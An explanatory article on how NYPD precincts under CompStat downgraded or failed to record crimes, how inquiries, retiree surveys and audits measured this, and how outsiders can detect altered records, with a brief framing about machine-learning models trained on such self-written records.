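# CompStat manipulation and machine learning from records that an organisation writes about itself

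## What is CompStat, and who writes the records it uses?

CompStat, short for "compare statistics", is a management system that the New York City Police Department (NYPD) introduced in 1994 and that many other police forces have since copied. The department counts the crimes reported in each precinct every week, and its most senior officers question the precinct commanders in person about the counts. The counts come from complaint reports, forms on which the commanders' own officers describe and classify each crime they learn of.

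A complaint report is an operational record, which is a record that an organisation makes in the course of its work. Police departments and companies now also train machine-learning models on such records. A model's only evidence about the events is what somebody wrote down. If the people who write the reports have a reason to make crime look lower, that reason can affect both the weekly count and a model trained on the reports.

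### The system and its meetings

Before CompStat, most criminologists and even most police executives doubted that the police could control crime. *Managing Crime Counts* (Smith and Purtell, 2006), a study of how the NYPD checks its figures, describes how departments in the 1970s and 1980s judged themselves by other measures, such as how fast a patrol car answered a call and what share of burglaries the police believed they had solved. William Bratton, who became New York's police commissioner in 1994, and Jack Maple, his deputy for crime strategy, thought the police could control crime, and they judged police performance by the crime rate.

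They built the system on four principles: collect accurate and timely intelligence, deploy officers rapidly, use tactics that work, and keep following up so that commanders answer for the results (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026, *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*). Accurate intelligence and accountability can conflict. The rest of the system needs accurate figures, but the more a commander's standing depends on them, the more the commander gains from figures that look good.

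Crime statistics had been running three to six months late, so the department made a special effort to produce them on time. It began to compile a "CompStat book" for each precinct, each borough command and the whole city, with complaints and arrests for the week, month and year to date. *Expert Report of Eli B. Silverman, Ph.D. & John A. Eterno, Ph.D.* describes the book and the strategy meetings that went with it, at first two a week. The department ranked commanders on their comparative crime figures, their plans, their enforcement activity and their ability to explain all this aloud. It often reassigned those who fell short.

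*30 years of Compstat, falling homicide rates* (2024), a column by the director of the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), an American association of police leaders, gives an eyewitness account of an early meeting. At seven in the morning, about 300 members of the department filled a large room. Bratton sat at the centre of a table, below a screen that showed a precinct's outline and its numbers for homicides, shootings, robberies and other crimes. The precinct's commander explained to the whole leadership what he or she was doing about them. Joe Dunne, who then ran the 75th Precinct in East New York, told the columnist that precinct commanders had previously had little face-to-face contact with a bureau chief, let alone the commissioner. Bratton also put promising commanders into hard precincts, gave them resources, and promoted those who succeeded.

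The column celebrates CompStat's thirtieth anniversary, while Silverman and Eterno wrote their report for Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer who was suing the city. Both accounts report that a commander's career depended on results. Since they were written for such different purposes, that point is fairly safe to believe.

Other cities took up the system quickly, often when a former NYPD official arrived as chief; Silverman and Eterno name Minneapolis, Newark, New Orleans, Baltimore and Philadelphia among them. Washington adopted elements of it from 2002. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014) report in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* that PERF surveyed 326 of its member agencies in 2011, and that 79% of the 166 that replied used CompStat. Agencies that used CompStat may have been more likely to reply, so the true share among members may have been lower.

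It is hard to tell whether CompStat reduces crime, because departments have usually introduced it alongside other changes, such as sending patrols to small high-crime areas. Britain's College of Policing calls the evidence limited. It also notes that several studies found departments tend to use CompStat meetings more to hold people to account than to solve problems.

On 3 December 2026 the NYPD (2026) reported that major crime had fallen 6.2% in the year to date. "Major crime" here means the seven felonies that CompStat follows most closely: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny and grand larceny auto (vehicle theft).

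### One stolen suitcase, from the call to the count

Smith and Purtell use a small theft to show how much judgement goes into a crime figure. A visitor to New York puts her suitcase down at the kerb while she hails a taxi, and when she looks back it has gone. Their study is friendly to the police. The New York City Police Foundation paid for it, and Smith and Purtell relied on interviews with senior staff and on written procedures, without watching any audits or testing the samples. The study describes in detail how the process is meant to run, but is weaker evidence of how it runs in practice.

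The visitor calls 911 and most likely says that she has been robbed. The operator enters a first description of the incident and sends a car. Neither has a stake in the precinct's crime total, though the visitor may have a reason to give a high estimate of what was in the case, since that could increase her insurance payment. Because the call record is created outside the precinct, it can later be used to check the precinct's own records.

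An officer arrives, radios a classification to the dispatcher, and takes notes on a "scratch" report before completing the complaint report. The officer has more power over the record than anyone who handles it later, because he or she can decide that no crime took place, choose which details of a confused story go into the narrative, and pick the category. If an incident involves several offences, only the most serious enters the official count. CompStat does not rank patrol officers, but it does rank the commanders they work for.

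Officers are also supposed to question people who report crimes. Under CompStat the department began to treat taking a report as the start of an investigation, and close questioning sometimes exposes a false claim, such as a "stolen" car that the driver did not want to return to the leasing company. Smith and Purtell concede that officers could abuse this practice if nobody checked it. A victim may find it hard to tell whether an officer is testing her story or trying to talk her out of making a report.

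A supervisor then reviews the report, and reviewers at precinct and borough level may too. Any of them can dispute the category. The supervisor answers to the precinct commander, who has the most direct stake in the precinct's figures. Borough commands have a less direct stake, but the CompStat book has a page for them as well.

The report goes into a central database. In the 2000s this was a system called Omniform, which stored complaints and arrests and made them available for statistical analysis across the department, according to an audit by the New York City Comptroller. The theft is then counted in the weekly total, but a change report can still reclassify it if the precinct learns more or a supervisor reconsiders. The senior officers whom Smith and Purtell interviewed named reclassification as one of three points at which misreporting could occur. The others were an officer's failure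 to file a report and the choice of a wrong category at the outset.

Two headquarters units checked for all three. The Quality Assurance Division checked whether radio calls led to reports, sampled each reporting unit's reports twice a year, and telephoned every fifth complainant in the sample to confirm the facts. The Data Integrity Unit reviewed the change reports. Both units were outside the precincts' and boroughs' chain of command and made the final decisions on classification, so no precinct's total reflected on the auditors personally. But the auditors belonged to a department whose commissioner announces the citywide total to the press. A prosecutor may view the theft differently again, but the crime figures use only the police classification.

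The Quality Assurance Division's tally, which Smith and Purtell reproduce, covers 233,537 reports reviewed between January 1999 and April 2005. Auditors moved 4,608 of them to a more serious category and 972 to a less serious one, so errors were rare but made crime look milder nearly five times as often as they made it look worse. This imbalance could arise because precincts were deliberately understating crime or because auditors read the law more strictly than officers did, and the tally can't distinguish between these explanations. Smith and Purtell say that the auditors did have such a bias.

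Honest revision also changes the totals. In *Reality Check*, an article for the New York policy journal Vital City, Hall (2026) compared the NYPD's first figures for February 2025 with the figures it was using for that month a year later. Major felonies had risen from 7,821 to 8,250, or 5.5%, and crimes on the subway from 135 to 162. Late reports cannot explain the gap, since the department files each crime under the date it was first reported. Instead, classifications had changed, as when a hospital finds a broken jaw and a misdemeanour assault becomes a felony. Hall attributes the change to routine auditing and rules out fraud, but notes that the revisions have gone in the same direction for eight years. The NYPD labels its first figures preliminary, as Gothamist's *Crime is mostly down in NYC* points out. But weekly CompStat meetings need recent figures, so commanders are held accountable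 largely for preliminary ones.

In Washington, too, an officer writes the report, a sergeant or lieutenant reviews it, and the approved data feed the published counts. But the D.C. Office of the Inspector General found that the city's police had closed their independent review unit in 2013 and never replaced it, and that the records system lacked basic controls over who could open and change an entry. The police agreed to restore a review function and to restrict access.

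### Where petit larceny ends

Whether the theft from the visitor counts towards CompStat's major total depends on what she lost. In New York, stealing property worth more than $1,000 is grand larceny, one of the seven major felonies. Stealing property worth $1,000 or less is ordinarily petit larceny, a misdemeanour that is not included in the total. Some thefts are grand larceny at any value, including the theft of a credit card or of anything taken from the victim's person. Robbery is theft by force or the threat of force, and is always a felony.

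Suppose the case held two business suits bought two years ago. Nobody can say exactly what they are worth. The theft may be above the line at the receipt price and below it at a second-hand price, and an officer could defend using either. The table gives slightly different versions of these facts.

| What happened | What the report states | Recorded category | Major felony? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcase taken from the kerb | Contents worth $1,100 | Grand larceny | Yes |
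| Suitcase taken from the kerb | Contents worth $900 | Petit larceny | No |
| Thief shoves the owner and takes the suitcase | A shove; contents worth $900 | Robbery | Yes |
| Thief shoves the owner and takes the suitcase | No shove; contents worth $900 | Petit larceny | No |

The last row is an example of downgrading, which means recording a crime in a less serious category than the facts require. The second row may be downgrading or a fair valuation, and a reader cannot tell which from the form alone. If the robbery in the last row had involved contents worth $1,100, leaving out the shove would have turned it into a grand larceny. The robbery count would have fallen by one, but the total of major felonies would not have changed.

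Police forces have exploited this kind of threshold before. In the 1970s, the FBI's national index of serious crime counted only thefts of more than $50. Smith and Purtell recount that investigators found Washington's police marking down the value of stolen goods to keep thefts under the limit. The FBI removed the incentive by counting all larcenies, but CompStat kept a value threshold.

Campbell's law and Goodhart's law both describe the danger. Campbell's law, which the American social psychologist Donald Campbell set out in 1976, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law, from a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely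 on it for control. Campbell's law fits crime reports better because it covers deliberate falsification. Eterno and colleagues quote it to introduce a survey in which retired NYPD officers described manipulated reports.

### What it means to learn from the record

Training a model means fitting it to past examples whose answers somebody has already recorded. For example, a police department that wants software to read a new theft report and predict its category might start with 10,000 old reports, which are the training data. From each report, its engineers take inputs called features, such as the hour, the type of place, the item stolen and the words of the narrative. The category on the old report is the label, which the model learns to predict. During training, the software predicts a category for each report, compares it with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce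 the error. It repeats this until most of the predictions match the labels.

A model can match its training data mostly by memorising it, so the engineers keep some reports out of training, perhaps 2,000 of the 10,000, and see how well the model predicts those. This held-out test measures agreement with the category the police recorded, because the file contains no other answer to compare against.

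An officer who leaves a shove out of the narrative changes one of the model's features, and an officer who records what is legally a robbery as petit larceny changes the label. How much either change matters depends on the model's purpose. Patternizr, which the NYPD trained to link crimes that the same person may have committed, also learned from police reports, but its task is different from that of the imaginary classifier here.

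CompStat's records involve three roles: a writer, a judged party and a learner. The writer creates or changes the record. In New York, this is first the responding officer, then the supervisors and auditors who can reclassify the crime. The judged party is the precinct commander, whom superiors rate by totals drawn from the reports. The learner may be a headquarters analyst deciding where to send patrols, or a model in training. The responding officer takes orders from the commander, while the learner is usually outside the precinct and has only the finished record.

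## How were New York's crime reports altered, and how strong is the evidence?

Retired officers, a whistleblower and two official inquiries have described how New York precincts made crime look lower than it was. Their accounts largely agree on the methods but differ on how often precincts used them and who was to blame. Some researchers have defended the department's figures.

### The reported methods

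In 2004 Robert Zink, then treasurer of the Patrolmen's Benevolent Association, the main union of New York police officers, published a list of ways to fake a fall in crime. Officers could file no report, record a felony as a misdemeanour, undervalue stolen property, count a series of crimes as one, or make it so hard to report a crime that the victim gave up. Silverman and Eterno quote the list in their report for Schoolcraft's lawsuit. The union was not neutral, and Smith and Purtell note that Peter Vallone, who chaired the City Council's public safety committee, said the charge seemed to come up during union negotiations. But evidence from other sources has since supported every item on the list except counting several crimes as one.

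The simplest method is not to write a report at all, which leaves no document for an auditor to find. Schoolcraft secretly recorded a roll call in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct on 12 October 2009 at which a supervisor told officers not to take a complaint report for a robbery if the victim would not go back to see the detectives. Silverman and Eterno point out that this instruction broke department rules.

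Officers could also discourage victims from pursuing a report. Police investigators later found that when an elderly man reported a burglary, staff at the same precinct sent him to a different one. They also told a woman whose car was missing to wait a few days in case it reappeared. When another woman reported a robbery at knifepoint, a sergeant told officers that she would be locked up if no surveillance camera showed the robbery. She gave up, and nobody filed a report. *The NYPD Tapes Confirmed*, a Village Voice article on the investigators' unpublished findings, describes these cases.

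When police did record a complaint, they could lower the value of the stolen goods. *Here's Why the NYPD Changes Your Stolen Property to Lost Property*, a news article, gives an example from a 2013 review of the department's crime figures by a committee of former federal prosecutors. A desk officer had scratched out the item values on a complaint report to bring the total below $1,000, the threshold for grand larceny. Other officers seem to have looked for a defensible lower price. The Society Pages, a sociology website, quotes a New York Times report that officers searched eBay for cheap equivalents of what a victim had lost. The sociologist Moskos (2010) gives the example of a stolen $2,000 laptop whose model sells on eBay for less than $1,000.

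Recording a theft as lost property removes it from the crime figures, because losing something is not a crime. In 2008 a man told the 81st Precinct that three men had beaten him and taken his wallet and phone. The precinct's report classed this as lost property and said he did not feel he was the victim of a crime. But two officers had told him the reason was that he could not identify the attackers. An earlier article in The Village Voice found that lost-property reports across the city rose 44% from 1997 to 2004, and suggested that thefts were being hidden. The rise by itself is weak evidence of this, because people were also carrying many more phones that they could lose.

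The last method is to rewrite the account to fit a lesser crime. The 2013 committee found robbery reports that left out the use of force or the number of attackers, so the crime looked like a larceny. One retired officer told Eterno and colleagues about a clear robbery that became two misdemeanours, a larceny and an assault. Another said a commander might "suggest" that a burglary was a criminal trespass. Rewriting is harder to spot in the file than a wrong category, because the narrative then matches the category.

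*Here's Why the NYPD Changes Your Stolen Property to Lost Property* reports that at least one officer told the 2013 committee he might inflate crime, rather than understate it, at the end of the year or before some milestone. He did not want his superiors to expect more of him and make him a "victim of his own success". Commanders have to beat the previous year's figures, so a higher count this December makes next December's target easier. This is one man's account of what he might do and doesn't establish how common the practice was, but it does show that a target can produce errors in both directions.

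### What retired officers remember

Eterno, a retired NYPD captain who became a criminologist, and Silverman, a professor emeritus at John Jay College of Criminal Justice, have surveyed former officers twice. In 2008 they wrote to all retired members of the Captains Endowment Association, whose members hold the rank of captain or above, and received 491 anonymous replies. According to their court report, which gives no response rate, 160 respondents knew of changes to crime reports. Of these, 53.8% considered the changes highly unethical, 23.8% considered them moderately so, and the rest saw little or nothing wrong with them. Some of the changes may have been ordinary corrections. Respondents who had served under CompStat also reported more pressure to downgrade crimes than those from the previous era, according to *The Crime Numbers Game*, Rutgers' review of Eterno and Silverman's book on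 the subject.

The second survey, in 2012, was larger and had a more specific main question. Working with Arvind Verma of Indiana University, the researchers e-mailed 4,069 retirees of all ranks who had registered on an NYPD website for former officers. After two reminders, 1,962 (48.2%) had replied. The researchers excluded those who had retired before 1981 or gave no usable year of retirement, which left 1,770. They asked respondents whether they had personal knowledge of any instance in which somebody changed a crime report to make the numbers look better than they were. They also asked them to rate several kinds of pressure from management on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who had retired in 1994 or later were asked to answer only for the years since 1994, when CompStat began.

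| Year of retirement | Answered the main question | Knew of altered reports | Knew of five or more instances | Average pressure to downgrade | Average pressure to report accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 469 | 30.3% | 15.4% | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 403 | 34.5% | 13.4% | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 860 | 55.5% | 28.5% | 5.63 | 5.28 |

Almost a third of the officers who retired before CompStat knew of altered reports, so CompStat did not introduce the practice. The share rose sharply among those who retired after 2001. Eterno and colleagues suggest that CompStat began well but became a numbers game under Mayor Michael Bloomberg and his police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, when crime had already fallen far and further falls were harder to achieve.

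Differences in how long officers had worked under CompStat may also explain part of the jump. An officer who retired in 1996 had worked under it for two or three years, and one who retired in 2010 for about sixteen, so the later retiree had more chance of coming across at least one altered report. This does not explain the gap between the first group and the last, because officers who retired before 1994 could draw on their whole careers and still reported far less alteration, though they were recalling events at least 18 years old and may have forgotten some. The survey therefore better supports the claim that alteration grew at some point under CompStat than the claim that it grew after 2001.

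Self-selection may also have biased the results, because these retirees chose to register on the website and about half of them then chose to answer. Eterno and colleagues argue that people who register are likely to favour the department, since they have volunteered to help it in emergencies. But officers with a grievance may have been the keenest to reply. Of those who answered, 758 said that they knew of altered reports. If they told the truth, at least about 19% of everyone contacted knew of such reports, even if nobody who ignored the e-mail did. The researchers concede that "personal knowledge" could include something learned from a third person.

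The survey also links altered reports to pressure from superiors. Each additional point in a retiree's rating of the pressure to downgrade crimes was associated with 36% higher odds of knowing about altered reports, after controlling for other kinds of pressure, year of retirement and personal characteristics. Rank, race, sex and education made no clear difference. However, both answers came from the same person, and a retiree who was bitter about management might rate the pressure as high and also be more likely to remember or assume manipulation. The correlation is therefore only modest evidence that pressure was the cause.

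None of this evidence shows what share of reports were altered. The survey counts officers, and an officer who knew of five altered reports in fifteen years falls into the same category as one who knew of five hundred. Measuring the share requires examining the reports themselves.

### Adrian Schoolcraft and the 81st Precinct

The city admitted in *Schoolcraft v. The City Of New York et al* that Schoolcraft joined the NYPD in July 2002 and spent most of his career on patrol in the 81st Precinct, in the Bedford-Stuyvesant area of Brooklyn. Between June 2008 and October 2009 he secretly recorded roll calls, supervisors, street encounters and station-house talk. Our Time Press' *Village Voice Expose* reports that the recordings total hundreds of hours.

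On 7 October 2009 he spent three hours with five members of the Quality Assurance Division, the headquarters unit that audits crime reports. *NYPD Tapes 4* (Rayman, 2010) reports that he told them his superiors were refusing complaints and downgrading crimes, and that they promised a substantial investigation. The roll-call instruction about robbery victims came five days later. On 31 October a deputy chief and the precinct commander had officers drag him from his apartment and take him to a hospital, which kept him in its psychiatric ward for six days. He then sued for $50 million, claiming retaliation, according to NYPD Confidential. The department denied retaliating.

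The department's own investigation is better evidence about the crime reports than the forced hospital stay that made the case famous. Investigators interviewed about 45 members of the precinct, examined hundreds of documents and finished a 95-page report in June 2010. The department did not release it, but the Village Voice obtained a copy and published the findings in March 2012. The investigators had substantiated 11 of the 13 cases that Schoolcraft brought to them, then looked for others. In all, they found 46 crimes that were missing from the precinct's statistics because it had mishandled them. It had misclassified 25, the reports on 16 were missing, and staff had never entered five in the computer system. In a separate seven-week sample, 7% of the major felonies had not reached that system. The investigators also found seven crimes that were first classified as felonies, then as misdemeanours,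 and long afterwards as felonies again.

The investigators concluded that there had been a "concerted effort to deliberately underreport crime" in the precinct. This is the best evidence of deliberate alteration in New York, because they could question both officers and victims and check their accounts against the paperwork, and because their own department had every reason to prefer a different conclusion.

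The department disciplined or charged five officers, two sergeants and the precinct commander, Steven Mauriello, and transferred most of the precinct's leadership. Mauriello denied wrongdoing. Roy Richter, the president of the captains' association, said that the charges against Mauriello concerned a single car-theft report and what he had told investigators about it, and were unrelated to the wider findings. He also said that auditors had rated the precinct very highly before the investigation.

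He meant that in Mauriello's defence, but it is also a reason to doubt the audits. Of the 46 mishandled crimes, 21 had no report in the system for auditors to sample. The auditors also checked radio calls, but that could not reveal cases where the victim walked into the station house, as several did in the 81st Precinct. A misclassified report could also pass the audit if an officer had rewritten the narrative to match the classification, unless the auditors happened to telephone that victim.

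The department has also rejected a whistleblower's claims. Sergeant Robert Borrelli gave its audit division at least a dozen reports from the 100th Precinct in Queens that he said had been deliberately downgraded. Kelly said the auditors had found all of Borrelli's allegations unsubstantiated, according to ABC11's *Cmsr. Kelly speaks out on crime stats investigation*. The same division had confirmed most of Schoolcraft's claims, so it could find against a precinct. No outsider has published a check of its work on Borrelli's reports.

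### The former prosecutors' review

In January 2011, after Schoolcraft's recordings had appeared in the press, Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to examine how the department audited its crime figures. The group, which called itself the Crime Reporting Review Committee, had no subpoena power and relied on what the police gave it. One member, Robert Morvillo, died before the work was finished, and the other two, David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy, completed it. The department released their 60-page report in July 2013.

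*NYPD Downgrades Crimes Despite Its Best Efforts, Report Finds* (2013) gives the error rates from the department's own audits for 2010 as 1.6% overall and 2.1% for robbery. Even rates this low can mean many missing felonies if the errors occur in a large category. In 2004, for example, New York recorded 85,369 petit larcenies and 48,763 grand larcenies. If 2% of the petit larcenies had actually been grand larcenies, about 1,700 felonies would have been missing, or 3.5% of the grand larceny total.

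The department corrected the errors its auditors found, but it did not adjust its yearly totals for similar errors in the reports they had not sampled. The committee did so by applying the error rates to whole categories. It estimated that in 2009 the department had recorded more than 2,000 grand larcenies as petit larceny, lost property and the like (Morganteen, 2013). It also estimated 619 additional felony assaults in 2009, on a recorded total of just over 16,000, and 782 in 2010.

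The corrections changed the trends less than the totals. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) lists the changes from 2009 to 2010. Robbery had risen by 5.4% instead of the official 4.8%, and felony assault by 2% instead of 1.1%. Burglary had fallen by 4% instead of 4.3%, and grand larceny by 2.9% instead of 3.6%. Each official figure was too favourable by less than one percentage point.

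These estimates include every honest mistake that the auditors caught, so they are not a count of manipulated reports, though people have cited them as one. The committee did not say how many of the errors were deliberate, and the share could be small. The estimates also leave out crimes for which nobody filed a report, so the true number of missing felonies could be higher.

The committee was more definite about the audits' weak points. They concentrated on human error, and there were few other controls to stop an officer who wanted to manipulate a report. When auditors found a high error rate for larceny in a precinct, they did not look harder at its larcenies the next time. Eterno and colleagues quote a passage on precincts where "egregious" errors persisted even though supervisors had reviewed the reports. The committee thought this could mean that the supervisors were not reviewing them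 properly or, at worst, that they were taking part in the downgrading. Audits from roughly 2009 to 2011 found at least 800 misclassifications, but between 2002 and 2011 the department pursued only 20 cases, against 53 officers, and disciplined about 30 of them.

Yet the committee also called the audit programme "robust" and "professional", and Kelley told reporters that it was the most robust in the country. This praise is consistent with the committee's criticism, because most police departments checked very little. Smith and Purtell had surveyed eight other large departments and found that none came close to New York's audit system.

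The committee went to some length to cast doubt on Eterno and Silverman's claim that pressure from above caused the problem. The officers and commanders it interviewed all said that they felt no pressure from their superiors to manipulate reports. Eterno replied, in Morganteen's article, that the committee had spoken only to people from four precincts that the police department had picked. His objection is fair, because a serving officer who admits to such pressure in an interview his employer arranged is either confessing to misconduct or accusing his boss. Anonymous retirees have less to fear, though some may hold grudges. The committee's own report also includes the officer who thought of inflating his figures because of what his superiors would expect next. He felt some kind of pressure, even if nobody had told him to falsify anything.

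### The case for the department's figures

Smith and Purtell's 2006 review is the most detailed defence of the NYPD's crime figures. It describes the audits and also tests the figures themselves. If officers were turning more and more grand larcenies into petit larcenies, grand larceny should have made up a shrinking share of all larcenies. The share changed little, from 37% in 1987 to 35% in 1994, 33% in 2001 and 36% in 2004, and the monthly figures from 1997 onwards show no trend. In *City Police Crime Statistics Trustworthy, Researchers Say*, Smith told The New York Sun that the steady ratio showed there was no systemic downgrading.

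The test is evidence against the hypothesis that officers moved a growing share of grand larcenies into petit larceny, but it can't rule out much else. The ratio would also have been steady if precincts had downgraded the same share of thefts every year. Thefts that were recorded as lost property, or for which nobody took a report, are missing from the larceny total and would change the ratio only if they were mostly grand or mostly petit larcenies.

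Smith and Purtell's own table also shows a problem with the $1,000 threshold. Until November 1986 the threshold was $250, and grand larcenies made up 60% of the total that year. In 1987, with the threshold at $1,000, they made up 37%. The share therefore depends heavily on how high the threshold is relative to prices. The threshold then stayed at $1,000 while American consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 1987 and 2004. Other things being equal, more thefts should have crossed it each year and the share should have risen. But electronics became cheaper and thieves may have changed what they stole, so the flat share doesn't prove downgrading, though it isn't clear that honest recording would have produced it either.

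Smith and Purtell attribute the rise after 2002 to stricter auditing. If they are right, precincts had previously been recording some grand larcenies as petit larcenies, which casts some doubt on the conclusion that the records were sound. Their larceny figures also end in 2004, before Schoolcraft made his recordings.

Comparisons with records from outside the police are more persuasive, because precinct commanders do not control those records. Smith and Purtell summarise a 2003 study for the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which Patrick Langan and Matthew Durose compared New York's police figures with a national survey that asks households whether they have been victims of crime. The two series moved together, and more closely after 1994 than before. Police counts of homicide also agreed well with those of the city's medical examiner. In his 2011 book *The City That Became Safe*,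 the criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police figures for murder with health department death records, and police figures for car theft with insurance claims. He found that the independent records confirmed the decline.

These checks work best for the crimes that are hardest to hide. A murder leaves a body, and the owner of an insured car needs a police report to claim for its theft. They are less useful for felony assault and grand larceny, where officers have more room for judgement. Eterno and colleagues point instead to emergency departments, where visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006 while the police reported a substantial decline. But the hospital data show only 224 visits for firearm assaults in 1999, when the city was still recording several hundred murders a year. Hospitals probably failed to code many assaults as assaults in the early years, so better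 coding later could explain some of the rise.

### Scale, blame and the long fall in crime

There is no reasonable doubt that some New York officers altered crime reports on purpose. The department's own investigators found that this had happened in the 81st Precinct. In 2015 the department also brought charges against 19 officers at a Bronx precinct, accusing them of mishandling complaints, Digital Journal reports. According to DNAinfo (2015), they mishandled 55 complaints over four months of 2014, which made the precinct's fall in crime appear to be 14% when it was really 11%.

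Nobody has measured the scale of the manipulation across the city. Bratton, who was commissioner again by 2015, called deliberate misrepresentation rare, while Eterno has said that it happens in every precinct. The evidence establishes neither claim. An investigation at the 112th Precinct in Queens also found dozens of felonies recorded as misdemeanours. In January 2012 Kelly issued an order reminding officers to take complaints and not to send victims to another precinct, which his spokesman called routine. Police sources told The Village Voice that investigators had found similar practices in other precincts. This suggests the problem went beyond a few bad precincts, but investigators tend to go where somebody has complained, so the precincts they visited are a poor guide to the rest. The committee estimated a shortfall of a few per cent in some categories, counting only crimes for which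 a report existed.

Responsibility is just as uncertain. The investigators who examined the 81st Precinct blamed Mauriello for an atmosphere that discouraged accurate reports, and found credible evidence that he had interfered with at least one. No official inquiry has traced an instruction to falsify reports to police headquarters. Such an instruction may not have been necessary if commanders who feared the weekly meetings let their sergeants know what kind of figures they wanted. Many of the retired officers describe this, and it fits CompStat's incentives, but it remains an inference about motives.

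Crime in New York could have fallen a great deal even if the police altered many reports. The number of recorded crimes equals the number of true crimes multiplied by the recording rate, which is the share of true crimes that are recorded in the correct category. By the NYPD's figures, major felonies fell by about 80% between 1990 and the early 2010s. Suppose the recording rate dropped from 95% to 75% over the same period, a far larger change than any inquiry has found. True crime would then have fallen to 0.20 × 0.95 / 0.75, or about 25%, of its original level, a decline of about 75%. For the whole decline to be false, the police would have had to go from recording every major felony to recording one in five. Murder, the hardest crime to hide, fell by 76%, from 1,951 in 1993 to 471 in 2009.

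The short-term changes that commanders have to explain are much easier to distort. If true crime stays level and the recording rate slips from 95% to 92%, recorded crime falls by about 3%. Routine corrections can be that large. The department first announced that major crime had fallen 3.4% in the second quarter of 2025, but its audited figures later put the fall at 0.5%, Gothamist found. A precinct where crime was flat could report a successful year by losing or downgrading only a few more reports in every hundred than it did the year before.

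## How can an outsider tell that crime records have been altered?

When a precinct loses or downgrades a few more reports in every hundred, its records still look much like honestly kept ones. An outsider can test them by rereading reports to see whether they fit their category, comparing that category with neighbouring ones, comparing the police count with records kept by others, or looking for statistical patterns that honest recording would be unlikely to produce. Each of these tests misses some kinds of alteration, and they are better at showing that records are wrong than why.

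### Rereading the reports

The most direct check is to draw a random sample of reports and compare each narrative with the category on the form. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Department Assault-Related Crime Statistics Classification and Reporting Audit* (2014) describes such a check on assault, battery and reckless conduct. The auditors drew 383 of the 83,480 reports the city's police filed for 2012. Several people, including a lawyer and a former prosecutor, classified the reports independently, and the auditors raised every disagreement with the police. Twelve reports, or 3.1%, had the wrong code, and the police agreed about all twelve. Given sampling error, the true rate was probably between 1.6% and 5.4%.

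Most of the errors were oversights. One officer, for example, recorded an attack on a former roommate as simple battery, when Illinois law treats it as domestic battery. Only three of the twelve errors affected the totals that Chicago used for CompStat or sent to the state. Chicago wrongly left two of these incidents out of its CompStat count and wrongly included the third, so the count for this sample was one too low.

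The audit therefore gives little sign of systematic downgrading. But the auditors compared each code only with the officer's own narrative, and the inspector general said they had not tested whether the narratives were true. If an officer had left a weapon out of the narrative, the report would still have passed the audit. To catch such an omission, an auditor has to contact the victim, as New York's auditors did with every fifth complainant in their samples.

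The same audit found a much larger error in how Chicago counted offences, rather than in how it classified them. Illinois tells police to count one offence for each victim of an aggravated assault or battery, while Chicago counted one for each report. Of the 383 sampled reports, 72 described such offences, with 95 victims between them, so Chicago's method undercounted the offences by 24%. The police said that the state had clarified its rule in 2010 and that the department's previous leadership had not changed its practice. The 24% does not measure hidden violence, because all 95 victims were in the department's own files and the counting method produced the error without anyone having to alter a report.

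Public concern about underreporting has also arisen in Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Dallas, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General. In Dallas, a newspaper reported in 2009 on an undercount of assaults.

### Where to draw the sample

Suppose auditors want to know how many thefts a city's police have recorded as lost property. The police hold 50,000 lost-property records for the year. The auditors choose 1,000 at random, phone the owners, and find that 40 of the items were stolen. That is 4% of the sample, so the auditors estimate that the police recorded about 2,000 thefts as lost property that year.

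Another sample of 1,000 records would have given a slightly different share. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or about 0.0062. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 4%, from 2.8% to 5.2%, or roughly 1,400 to 2,600 thefts.

The calculation works only if the auditors choose the records at random. The result also includes honest mistakes and thefts too small to count as major felonies. It is of little use for identifying who was responsible. In a city with 80 precincts, 40 errors average one for every two precincts, far too few to single out a commander.

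Suppose the auditors had checked grand larcenies instead, because the department judges its commanders by them. They could have reread every grand larceny report in the city without finding any of the 2,000, because a theft recorded as lost property is not in the grand larceny file. The only classification errors they could have found were reports that didn't belong in that file, and correcting those would have lowered the grand larceny count even further. A Chicago police team reviewed every report in the most serious categories, reclassifications made in the districts, and a random sample of all crime types. Only the last two checks could reveal a serious crime recorded as a minor one.

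Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) checked the crime records of all 43 police forces in England and Wales against the public's calls to the police, and reported the results in *Crime-recording* (2014). Its auditors listened to calls and read the call handlers' logs, decided under the national rules whether the police should have recorded a crime, and then looked for the crime record. They also checked crimes that victims had reported directly to a recording centre, and case files that specialist units kept on separate computer systems.

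| Where the auditors found the report | Crimes the police should have recorded | Crimes they did record | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident logs from call centres | 6,081 | 4,922 | 81% |
| Crime-recording centres | 799 | 783 | 98% |
| Separate systems, mostly in specialist units | 912 | 500 | 55% |

The first two rows make up the national sample of 6,880 crimes. After weighting the sample for the size of each force and the mix of crimes, HMIC estimated that the police recorded 81% of the crimes reported to them, give or take two percentage points. The unrecorded 19% came to more than 800,000 crimes a year. The police failed to record 33% of violent offences and 26% of sexual offences, compared with 11% of burglaries.

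Yet the police put 96% of the crimes they did record in the right category. An audit that reread only crime records, as Chicago's did, would have found an error rate of about 4% and missed the larger problem of crimes that were never recorded.

Even this approach works only if the original report left some trace. About 8% of recorded crime reached the police by routes that the auditors could not check in the same way, such as a conversation with an officer on patrol. One inspector happened to be at a police station's front counter when a woman reported the theft of her handbag, phone and £40. The clerk told her that he could not record a crime without the phone's serial number, which the rules do not require. HMIC says it would never have known about her report if the inspector had not been there.

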